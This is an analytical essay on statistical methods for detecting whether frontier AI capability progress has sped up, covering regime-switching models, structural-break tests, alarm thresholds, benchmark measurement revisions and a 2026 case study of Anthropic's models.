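Better timings of human workers would probably not settle the matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still change if METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

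### Regimes that are not there

A regime model may fit data that several smooth curves also fit, even when no regimes exist. Suppose the annual pace rises by exactly 1 point each quarter for twelve quarters, from 5.5 to 16.5 points a year. The first six quarters average 8 and the last six average 14, and these two averages explain 76% of the variance in the pace. A Markov-switching model would estimate a slow regime, a fast regime and a single switch halfway, despite the steady increase.

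The pace still rises within each half, which is a sign of the error, but a researcher could easily miss this rise with only six noisy gains per half.

Random drift can have the same effect. In the Kalman filter example, the difference between the average pace in the first two years of a four-year series and the average in the last two has a standard deviation of almost 4 points a year. Some of this variation comes from drift and the rest from luck and measurement noise. A rise from 8 to 16 points a year, like the one *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* reports for April 2024, would be about two standard deviations. Researchers who search for the best break date will find large differences more often than this standard deviation suggests, because they choose the date that makes the difference stand out.

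*Long Memory and Regime Switching* (Diebold and Inoue, 2001) analyses a related problem, that long memory and regime switching can be confused with each other. A series has long memory if the influence of a shock fades very slowly, so that values far apart in time are still correlated. Such a series can stay above its average for a long time and then below it, without any regimes. Conversely, Diebold and Inoue proved that when a series does switch between regimes, standard measures will indicate long memory if the switches are rare enough relative to the length of the series. The models they studied include Hamilton's Markov-switching model and Engle and Smith's model of permanent breaks.

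The two kinds of series are therefore easy to mistake for each other. Fitting a regime model to a series with long memory tends to produce a few long-lasting regimes, which is also what someone who believes in persistent regimes expects to find. More data doesn't necessarily help, because Diebold and Inoue's result holds even for very long series if switches remain rare. For forecasts over a few quarters, the mistake may be harmless, since both models predict that recent conditions will continue for a while.

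### A sudden change with a known cause

A smooth model does worst when the pace changes abruptly. Suppose the score is again 6 points above the prediction, and the Kalman filter then runs on each of the three possible futures. The table shows the filter's estimates of the pace in points per year. The old pace was 14 and the faster one is 28.

| What happens after the jump | At the jump | One quarter later | One year later |
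|---|---|---|---|
| Pace stays faster | 16.4 | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| One-time step | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| Back to the old line | 16.4 | 14.7 | 13.6 |

If the pace doubles, the filter's estimate moves only about two-thirds of the way to the new pace after a year. Its predictions are too low every quarter, by 6, 5.3, 4.5, 3.7 and 3 points. When the model is correct, the errors are independent and centred on zero, and five errors this large would occur less than once in 200 tries. A run of errors in the same direction is therefore a sign that the pace has changed faster than the drift allows.

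The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for such a change. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and Epoch's two trend lines are 4.7 points apart at that date. A smooth trend line can bend upwards but can't contain a step. Greenblatt's doubling times, which seemed to fall gradually, are also consistent with a break. If the doubling time dropped from 210 to 135 days at that release, the average for 2024 would be about 180 days, close to the 185 that Greenblatt reports.

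Direct comparisons favour a break only slightly. In Epoch's tests, separate lines predicted best, but some upward curves came close. Korenblit, a data science student, added a bent line to the item response analysis and compared it with a straight line by stacking, which finds the mix of models that predicts best. The bent line received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

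The dates are a further difficulty, because Korenblit's bend falls in early 2024 and Ho and colleagues found theirs in April, months before any reasoning model was public. A gradual speed-up through 2024 would explain this, as would errors of several months in the estimated dates. An earlier change may instead have started the faster pace, and reasoning then added a step.

A forecaster can combine the two views by letting the pace drift a little in most quarters and much more when there is a known reason for a change. Suppose the forecaster in the Kalman example hears of a new training method and, before the next score arrives, adds 2 points a quarter to the standard deviation of the pace. The 6-point surprise then raises the estimate from 14 to about 25 points a year, instead of 16.4. This works only if the forecaster can recognise an important method in advance. If the forecaster made the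 same adjustment for every method that a company calls a breakthrough, ordinary noise would cause repeated false alarms.

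## How many releases it takes to tell a lasting break from noise

A forecaster who waits for more releases before announcing a change of pace raises fewer false alarms but recognises a real change later. Statistical tests fix the chance of a false alarm in advance, usually at 5%, but their power, the chance of detecting a real change, is low in short series. Finding no break in a dozen AI releases is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

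### Known and unknown break dates

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It measures how much better separate lines before and after a chosen date fit than a single line:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / *k*] / [RSS₂ / (*n* − 2*k*)].

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and RSS₂ is the sum for the two lines together. The series has *n* observations, and *k* is 2 because each line has a level and a slope. With 17 observations and no real break, F exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time.

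That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. If the analyst tried a dozen dates and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) traces the usual solution to Quandt, who in 1960 suggested testing every possible break date and using the strongest result. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large that result tends to be when there is no break. For a long series and two coefficients, the 5% threshold for F rises from 3, when the date is chosen in advance, to about 6.

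The search also has to leave out dates near either end of the data. *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter under the Alternative* (2015) explains that the largest test statistic could otherwise grow without limit even if nothing had changed. A segment with only two models always seems to fit well, because a line can pass through any two points. An analyst who requires three models on each side can't date a break to the newest release until two more are out.

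Andrews's thresholds suit long series. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using a bootstrap instead, in which a computer generates many artificial series without a break and records the largest F in each. The paper also notes that, in a long series, a test for one break will reject "no break" even if there are two. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the new pace will last, because a fast period that began and then ended could also produce one.

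Another approach is to score each model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + (number of parameters) × ln(*n*).

The first term of the BIC falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 observations, each extra parameter adds 2.8 points to the BIC.

### Testing for a second regime

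The unknown-date problem is harder in a Markov-switching model. The natural test uses the likelihood ratio, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two-regime and one-regime models. Normally, if the simpler model is true, this ratio follows a known distribution that depends only on the number of extra parameters.

Bruce Hansen explained in 1992 why that fails here. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour (2024), in *MSTest*, describe four problems:

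- If there is only one regime, the second pace and the transition probabilities have no defined value. When both regimes average 3.5 points a quarter, a staying probability of 0.8 predicts exactly the same scores as one of 0.2, so the likelihood is flat where the usual theory needs a single peak.
- The theory also uses the slope of the likelihood at the one-regime model, which can be exactly zero whatever the data.
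- Transition probabilities can be 0 or 1, at the edge of their permitted range, where the standard approximations fail.
- The likelihood can have several peaks, and the highest may be far from the one-regime model.

The computer searches through many possible patterns of regimes and keeps the one that best matches the noise, so the likelihood ratio can be large even if the pace of progress never changed.

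Hansen's test uses an upper bound on the distribution of the likelihood ratio. The bound limits false positives but is often too cautious, so the test can miss real regimes. The test also requires a search over a grid of possible parameter values, which becomes slow when more than a few parameters can switch.

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour use simulation instead:

1. Fit the one-regime model to the real data.
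2. Generate, say, 99 artificial series from it, each as long as the real one.
3. Fit both models to every series and calculate the likelihood ratios.
4. Find the rank of the real ratio among the artificial ones.

If the real ratio is larger than 97 of the 99 simulated ratios, the *p*-value is (100 − 97) / 100 = 0.03. A more careful version repeats the simulation for other plausible values of the old pace and noise, and keeps the largest *p*-value. This version remains valid in small samples, so it suits AI data best.

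A quicker test, published by Jean-Marie Dufour and Richard Luger in 2017, uses only the errors left by the one-regime model. A mixture of two paces tends to make these errors lopsided or more spread out than a bell curve. But these properties don't depend on the order of the errors, so the test can suggest that two paces exist without showing that fast quarters come in runs.

### How long a doubled pace takes to show

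The running example gives a sense of the wait. A normal quarter brings an average gain of 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Suppose the forecaster knows when the speedup may have begun and wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of quarters needed is

*n* = [(1.64 + 0.84) × 2.5 / *d*]²,

where *d* is the increase in the average quarterly gain. The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

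| New pace | Quarters needed if the old pace is known | Quarters needed if eight earlier quarters are the only guide to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old | 13 | never enough |
| 2 times the old | 4 | 6 |
| 3 times the old | 1 | 1 |

Halving the increase in pace quadruples the wait. In the last column, the error in the estimate of the old pace never shrinks, so the test can't reach 80% power for a 1.5-fold speedup however long the new pace lasts. Every wait would be longer if the test also had to search for the date of the break.

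The table is in quarters, not releases, because extra releases average out measurement error but not luck in development. If all the noise comes from that luck, the total gain over a year is equally uncertain whether companies release four models or twelve.

### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested detection on simulated data whose true trend they knew. In their main example, capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. The example uses 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation drops scores below 5% or above 95%.

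Ho and colleagues then estimated capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, using a computer to find the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. They varied the new pace (two, four or eight times the old), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all).

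The method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when noise was at its baseline level and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would raise the chance of a faster pace from 20% to only 40%. In the running example, a single quarterly gain of 7 points has the same effect. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag cases for further study.

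Real data are less favourable than simulated data in at least three ways. Every simulated model is close to the trend line, so at 60 models a year, three months provide about 15 readings near the frontier. Real releases include many small, cheap models far below the frontier. Epoch AI's list of reasoning models has a new record about every seven weeks, so 15 records would take about two years.

The simulated noise is also all measurement error, without the lasting random shifts that make the waits in the table so long. The simulated pace stays constant for years, then changes on a single day and never changes back. A gradual speedup would take longer to detect, and the simulation doesn't test whether the method can tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

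### Two breaks in real data

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the BIC to the capabilities index. It uses the 17 record-setting models among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tests 5,000 possible dates for a change in slope, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and selects 8 April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

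The bent line has a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for the straight one. Epoch converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who initially thought the two lines equally likely would now give the bend a probability of 85%, and someone who started at 20% would give it 59%.

To test how much the result depends on individual models, Epoch resampled the 17 records with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speedup and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Progress therefore probably sped up, but with only 17 records, the size and timing of the speedup are very uncertain.

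The BIC also favors the bend too much, because it penalizes the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter. The date has no meaning without a bend, and searching over possible dates gives more chances to fit noise than estimating an ordinary parameter does. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour cite research showing that the BIC can be sensitive to the structure of a regime-switching model for related reasons. Epoch also compared the bend only with a straight line here, and considered smooth acceleration later, in its cross-validation.

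METR's time horizons give a stronger but more fragile result. In Epoch AI's list of these horizons, 13 models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 set a record. On the logarithm of those 13 horizons, a bent line has a BIC about 8 points lower than a straight one, and any bend between March and September 2024 fits almost equally well. The doubling time falls from between 8 and 13 months to about four and a half months. Without GPT-4, however, the bent line's advantage shrinks to about 0.1 points, effectively a tie. Epoch's own fit to METR's data put the change in October 2024 and the speedup at only 40%.

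The second break is more recent and concerns research judgement rather than general capability. *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests AI models on planning experiments for eight research tasks. Its compute multiplier compares the computing power that a human expert and a model need to reach the same score. A model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much computing power as the expert.

The trend again uses 17 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. One line explains 82% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, and two lines explain 96%. The scan's largest F is 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. *TasteVal* compares this with 3,000 artificial series without a break, and fewer than one in 1,000 produce an F as large.

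A given F is weaker evidence of a break when the date was chosen by searching the data. The performance multiplier, a second measure from the same experiments, compares final scores and ignores how much computing power the model used. Its largest F is 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. If the researchers had named that date in advance, the *p*-value would have been about 0.008. The bootstrap, which accounts for the search, gives a *p*-value of 0.12, so *TasteVal* reports no significant break.

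Uncertainty about the date of the break also makes the estimated pace less certain. When the researchers resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of draws and on GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3–4.8 months when the date is fixed at GPT-5.2, and about a third wider, 1.7–5.0 months, when the date is estimated too.

At least 91% of draws show a break under every variation of the analysis except dropping the two newest models, which lowers the share to 82%. The break also appears when capability scores replace release dates on the horizontal axis. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 points on the capabilities index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards, so a faster rise in general capability can't explain the whole change.

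*TasteVal*'s scan couldn't have found a break in spring 2024, because it requires three models on each side and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had come out by then. It is therefore no evidence against the earlier break. The scan also doesn't show that the new pace will last. The ten models released after GPT-5.2 cover less than a year, and a fast regime with a 0.80 probability of continuing each quarter would last a full year about 40% of the time.

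### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A forecaster using a regime-switching model can raise an alarm when the filtered probability of the fast regime passes a threshold. The table shows the effect of three thresholds in the running example. For simplicity, the forecaster judges each quarter separately, starting from a 20% chance of the fast regime.

| Threshold | Gain needed | False alarm in a normal quarter | Alarm in a fast quarter | Average wait if the fast regime continues |
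|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 points | 14% | 62% | 1.6 quarters |
| 50% | 7.7 points | 5% | 39% | 2.6 quarters |
| 80% | 10.2 points | 0.4% | 10% | 10 quarters |

Over two years of normal progress, the chance of at least one false alarm is 70% with the lowest threshold, 31% with the middle one and 3% with the highest. But the highest threshold would miss most fast regimes, since they last only five quarters on average.

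The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed speedup).

The forecaster should act when the probability of a speedup reaches 20% if missing one is four times as bad as a false alarm, or 80% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. A safety team that can easily run extra tests might choose the lower threshold, and a company deciding whether to halt a project might choose the higher one.

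Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a rule near the cautious extreme. It would raise an alarm when any major AI company's models improve at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for at least three months. The trend comes from a fixed past period, so a gradual speedup can't raise the baseline.

The rule raised no alarm when tested on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's internal index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to trigger an alarm. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, only 61 days earlier, the ratio rises to 3.3, which shows why such a rule needs a minimum period between the releases it compares.

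Anterola and colleagues propose a rule, adapted from OpenAI's safety policy, that triggers when a company progresses at five times the normal pace for three months. They calculate that this adds a year's worth of extra progress, as much as a year at twice the normal pace, which is the standard in Anthropic's policy. Noise alone would almost never trigger the proposed rule, but a company that doubled its pace and kept it there would never trigger it either, even though it would meet Anthropic's standard after a year.

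An alarm based on the filtered probability can catch a steady doubling because evidence from moderate gains accumulates, at a rate that depends on the assumed persistence. The table shows a run of quarters with 7-point gains, the fast regime's average, again starting from 20%.

| Quarters of 7-point gains | Independent states | Persistent states | Change-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
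| 2 | 40% | 59% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% | 85% |
| 4 | 40% | 79% | 94% |

The model with independent states never reaches a 50% threshold, however many such quarters occur. The other two models pass it in the second quarter. With a 90% threshold, the change-point model raises an alarm after a year, while the persistent model levels off at about 86% and rises above that only with an unusually large gain.

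## Whether the measuring scale changed instead of the pace

Every method of detecting a speedup depends on the scores that go into it. The basic filter treats a score as the true level plus noise, so it can't represent a change in the test itself. A fuller equation is

measured score = offset + stretch × true level + measurement noise.

A constant offset and stretch do not create false shifts in the series, but a change in either can create one without any difference in the AI models. If the offset rises by 5 points, every later score is 5 points higher, and the series shows a one-time step. If the stretch rises from 1 to 1.2, a true pace of 14 points a year appears as 16.8, and the series shows a lasting speedup.

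### A revised set of tasks

METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new testing software, which had a fairly small effect.

METR re-estimated 14 models this way. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their time horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. Lowering the old models and raising the new ones makes the trend steeper:

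| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Joining old scores to new ones would be worse than using either set alone. The revision raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, which is 0.63 of a doubling, or about 3 points on the capabilities index. If a forecaster switched to the new tasks in a normal quarter with a gain of 3.5 points, the gain would appear to be 6.7 points. In the running example, the filter would then put the chance of a fast regime at 36% instead of 9%.

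Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the stretch directly. For the seven systems in the audit with both an old and a new horizon, Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

If β were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same amount and left the doubling time unchanged. The estimate of β was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.21 gives 90 days, almost exactly METR's new figure. The change of tasks can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the two columns.

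The task revision can't account for the whole speedup. *METR Time Horizons* describes the update as confirming that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Most of that difference already appeared on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 196 days over the full period since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. The revision shortened the post-2024 doubling time from 109 days to 89.

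### An index that changes with its contents

The scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index can change whenever Epoch AI refits it. Some changes are harmless. *General capability* points out that GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 and now scores 150, only because Epoch chose different units. A bigger concern in the essay is uneven changes, which move some models further apart and others closer together.

Benchmark designers target abilities on which current models differ. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, a real slowdown could look like steady progress. Detecting this with the index requires assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, though each curve may be shifted or stretched. *General capability* argues that this assumption is doubtful, and that the 2024 speedup could be an artefact that the index and the time horizon share.

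Stable model rankings are weak evidence that a measured rate of progress is reliable, because the rate depends on the distances between models, which can change a lot while the order stays the same. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to calculate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. When Zhu dropped benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998). But the annual rate of price change shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate of 0.73.

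Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a version that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The original method estimated a single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing errors. The Bayesian version produces a probability distribution over all such sets. The probability that one AI model is better than another is the share of that distribution in which its capability is higher.

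Separate intervals for two models' scores aren't enough to calculate the probability that one model is really better, because the errors in the scores are related. A benchmark that is easier than the index assumes, for example, raises both scores. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, and the 90% interval for its score extends about 3 points either side. If the older score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, the chance that Claude Fable 5 was really better would be 61%. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it would be 74%. A filter also needs this correlation, because the noise in a gain depends on how much the two scores' errors cancel out.

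These probabilities still depend on the model being right. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies the treatment of perfect scores as one choice that matters. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless the analyst replaces it with a slightly lower one. On the curve for the OTIS Mock AIME competition problems, 87% corresponds to 150 index points, and extending the curve puts 99% at about 162 points and 99.9% at about 172. The effect on the whole index is smaller, because the index combines many benchmarks, but it is largest for the newest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

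The new method was in use by mid-November 2026, so comparing that autumn's scores may mix two versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169 could partly reflect the change in method. Artificial Analysis also changed its separate index that autumn. The 27 October version added two benchmarks and upgraded three evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable either.

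### Tests that are too easy for the newest models

A test can also measure differently near the top of its range, even when its tasks stay the same, because only a few tasks determine the estimate there. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

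*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to show trends over short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks (METR, 2026). But METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

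Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed another sign of trouble in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the trend for 50% reliability, but close to a straight line for 80%. METR's formula shows how this can happen. For each model it fits

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length),

so the 50% horizon is log₂(4) × ln(2)/β, or 1.39/β, doublings longer than the 80% horizon. A slightly flatter curve, with a smaller β, moves the two apart. When a model solves most of the tasks, β depends on a handful of long ones.

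Fithian compared this formula with a version that uses the same slope, β, for every AI model. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of the 12 measures. It also makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model, so one can't jump without the other. The gap that the readers noticed was therefore probably at least partly noise in a single model's slope.

Fithian found that difficulty is roughly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, which could also explain the speedup that analysts found in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. The frontier crossed most of the flat stretch between those dates, so steady progress would have looked like a speedup during that period.

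Progress beyond that stretch is a better test. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling about every 113 days. That is much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days, although both models' horizons are uncertain. The flat stretch may have exaggerated the speedup or shifted its date, but it can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards.

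Another weakness is that most of the long tasks' lengths are estimates. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If every estimate were double the true length, all the horizons in that range would be too long by the same factor. If only the longest were too high, the pace would be wrong too. For example, if one-hour tasks really take an hour but tasks estimated at eight hours take four, a rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would look like three doublings when there had been only two.

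ErnestScribbler shows that these errors affect the level much more than the pace. An error as large as the typical difference between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times hardly changed in the same analysis. METR's note explains that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors related to length make little difference to the long-run trend. The note expresses less confidence about the trend in 2025 alone, which depended on long tasks.

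Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 to extend their range. According to Newsroom America, they added tasks estimated to take people far longer, and more open-ended work. Longer tasks cost more to time, and open-ended ones are difficult to grade automatically. In one of the new tests, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Companies also train their models on tasks that a computer can grade, which can inflate scores on tests of that kind. According to METR's note, avoiding this would require tasks more realistic than the companies' own. The longer a test stays in use, the more companies can train towards it, and the resulting rise in scores would look like faster progress.

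### A frontier made only of records

Record scores tend to be too high, and the error grows with the number of companies competing. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average, while a single company's score would have no such bias. If the number of companies at the frontier rose from one to four over a year, the record would gain about 2 extra points, and a pace of 14 points a year would appear to be 16.

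If the number of competitors stayed constant, the bias would be the same at the start and the end, so it would produce no false speedup. But the number of releases can change. *General capability* describes a hypothetical company that could release either one much stronger model in January or a hundred small upgrades on the way to it. The final level is the same, but the upgrades provide many more chances to set a record by luck.

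Missing models create a different distortion. METR says its time-horizon list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 the list had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. When the leading model is missing, the next model measured appears to account for all the progress since the previous model on the list. Calculating gains per unit of time corrects most of this. Including every model near the frontier, each with its own measurement error, reduces both distortions.

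### Adding the instrument to the filter

The simplest fix is to give each score its own measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is the width of the 90% interval divided by 3.3. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.5 points wide, so its standard deviation is about 2 points. The filter adds the variance of this error to the variance from luck in development, allowing for any correlation with the previous score's error.

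The error should grow as a test becomes too easy. On the logistic curve, a small error in a benchmark score translates into an error in capability of

error in score / [α × *p* × (1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the score and α is the benchmark's slope. The table shows this error relative to its size at a score of 50%. A fixed error might come from a broken task, while a sampling error comes from testing a limited number of tasks.

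| Score on the benchmark | Effect of a fixed error | Effect of sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 25 | 5.0 |

For a result such as "at least 16 hours", the filter should use the probability of a gain at or above the lower limit, rather than the bell curve's height at one gain. In the running example, a gain of at least 7 points is 6.2 times as likely in a fast quarter as in a normal one, so it raises the chance of a fast regime from 20% to 61%. A gain of exactly 7 points raises it to only 40%. A result cut off by a ceiling can therefore still be good evidence of a large gain, provided the lower limit is reliable.

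To account for revisions, the model needs a second hidden state for whether the measuring scale has changed. The filter then tracks four combinations: a normal or fast pace, with or without a revision. Suppose the gain is 9.5 points, and a revision adds or removes a random number of points, with a standard deviation of 5. The prior probability of the fast regime is again 20%.

| Assumption about the instrument | Chance of the fast regime | Chance of a revision |
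|---|---|---|
| It can't have changed | 73% | 0% |
| 10% chance that it changed this quarter | 66% | 16% |
| It certainly changed this quarter | 29% | 100% |

A known revision to the scale removes most of the evidence that a jump reflects a speedup, while the possibility of an unlikely one makes little difference. Forecasters should therefore check for announced changes before they interpret a jump. Data from later quarters also helps if the revision changed only the scale's offset, because that distorts a single gain. If the revision changed the stretch, it affects every later gain, so waiting doesn't help distinguish it from a faster pace.

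The new scores alone can only be used to estimate the pace multiplied by the stretch. A measured 16.8 points a year could be a true pace of 14 with a stretch of 1.2, or a true pace of 16.8 with no stretch. Separating the two requires anchors, which are models with scores on both versions of the test. Costa's seven anchors only narrow the stretch to between 1.02 and 1.39, so 89 days on METR's new tasks could correspond to anywhere from 91 to 124 days on the old ones. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 anchors, and recommends choosing them in advance to cover the full range of scores.

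A second, independent test could also distinguish a change in the scale from a change in pace, since a revision to one test wouldn't affect the other. But Costa's audit found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in its sample came from METR's time-horizon programme. After weighting each source by its share, the sample is equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones from such records but concluded that the data could not support this without strong assumptions. Only seven of 62 systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, so the public record is also of little help in estimating how growth in computing power affects the chance of leaving a regime.

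Even after these corrections, forecasters can usually rank models that are far apart, and they can estimate the long-run trend on a given set of tasks. They can also compare the pace before and after a date if the same tasks cover both periods and neither period is near the ceiling. METR's old tasks meet the first condition for 2024, and results on them show a speedup. A change of pace within one or two quarters is much harder to establish, especially if it coincides with a revision.

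### Shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam objected in November 2026 that benchmark horizons are far too long for real research work. At 80% reliability, index-based horizons were 33 times as long as internal horizons for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also compared the companies' figures with the estimated frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours, and got ratios of 133 and 177, which imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are the fairer test of the conversion because they compare horizons for the same models.

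If the internal horizon were always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both would double at the same rate. The internal horizon would lag by about five doublings, or 22 months at 130 days per doubling. METR has found something like this between kinds of tasks. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, but the exponential trends were similar across the domains it studied.

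Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon fell further behind the benchmark trend between June and October. If the benchmark horizon doubles while the internal horizon stays the same, the ratio rises from 33 to 66, and a forecast of research work based on the benchmark will overestimate the rate of progress as well as the level. A growing gap would be evidence that progress is slower on messy work than on benchmark tasks.

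Naam's comparison would not show that either pace had changed, because that would require comparable OpenAI figures from before June. OpenAI's internal measure may also drift, because employees tend to give harder work to better models, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. The comparison also can't test the jump of November 2026, since the OpenAI figures end in October and Anthropic, whose model produced the jump, has not published similarly detailed data.

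## A test case: Anthropic's models from April to November 2026

Anthropic tracked its own models on the AECI throughout 2026, and in the autumn METR compared that record with scores for models the company had not released. The case is a useful test because it has a large jump, an ordinary model soon afterwards, and then half a year of further scores. But the evidence reached the public out of order, so a forecaster outside Anthropic had to judge the jump in April without the internal scores that later mattered most.

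### The jump in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. It scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the AECI, a measure Anthropic introduced in the Mythos Preview system card, which contains the model's test results. The AECI is based on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

To look for a speedup, Anthropic used a breakpoint regression and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It used only models that had set a company record, each at its best-scoring settings. The answer depended heavily on where the break was:

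| Break placed at | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later break leaves a segment of only 61 days, with one model at each end. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, the segment's slope would be too steep by 18 points a year. Starting the segment at Opus 4.5 instead would reduce that slope error by more than half.

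An error of that size was plausible. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few results helped to estimate its score, and Anthropic called the error bars "quite large". The company considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. When Anthropic refitted the index without some groups of benchmarks and models, the bend remained but its size varied significantly. The company concluded that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

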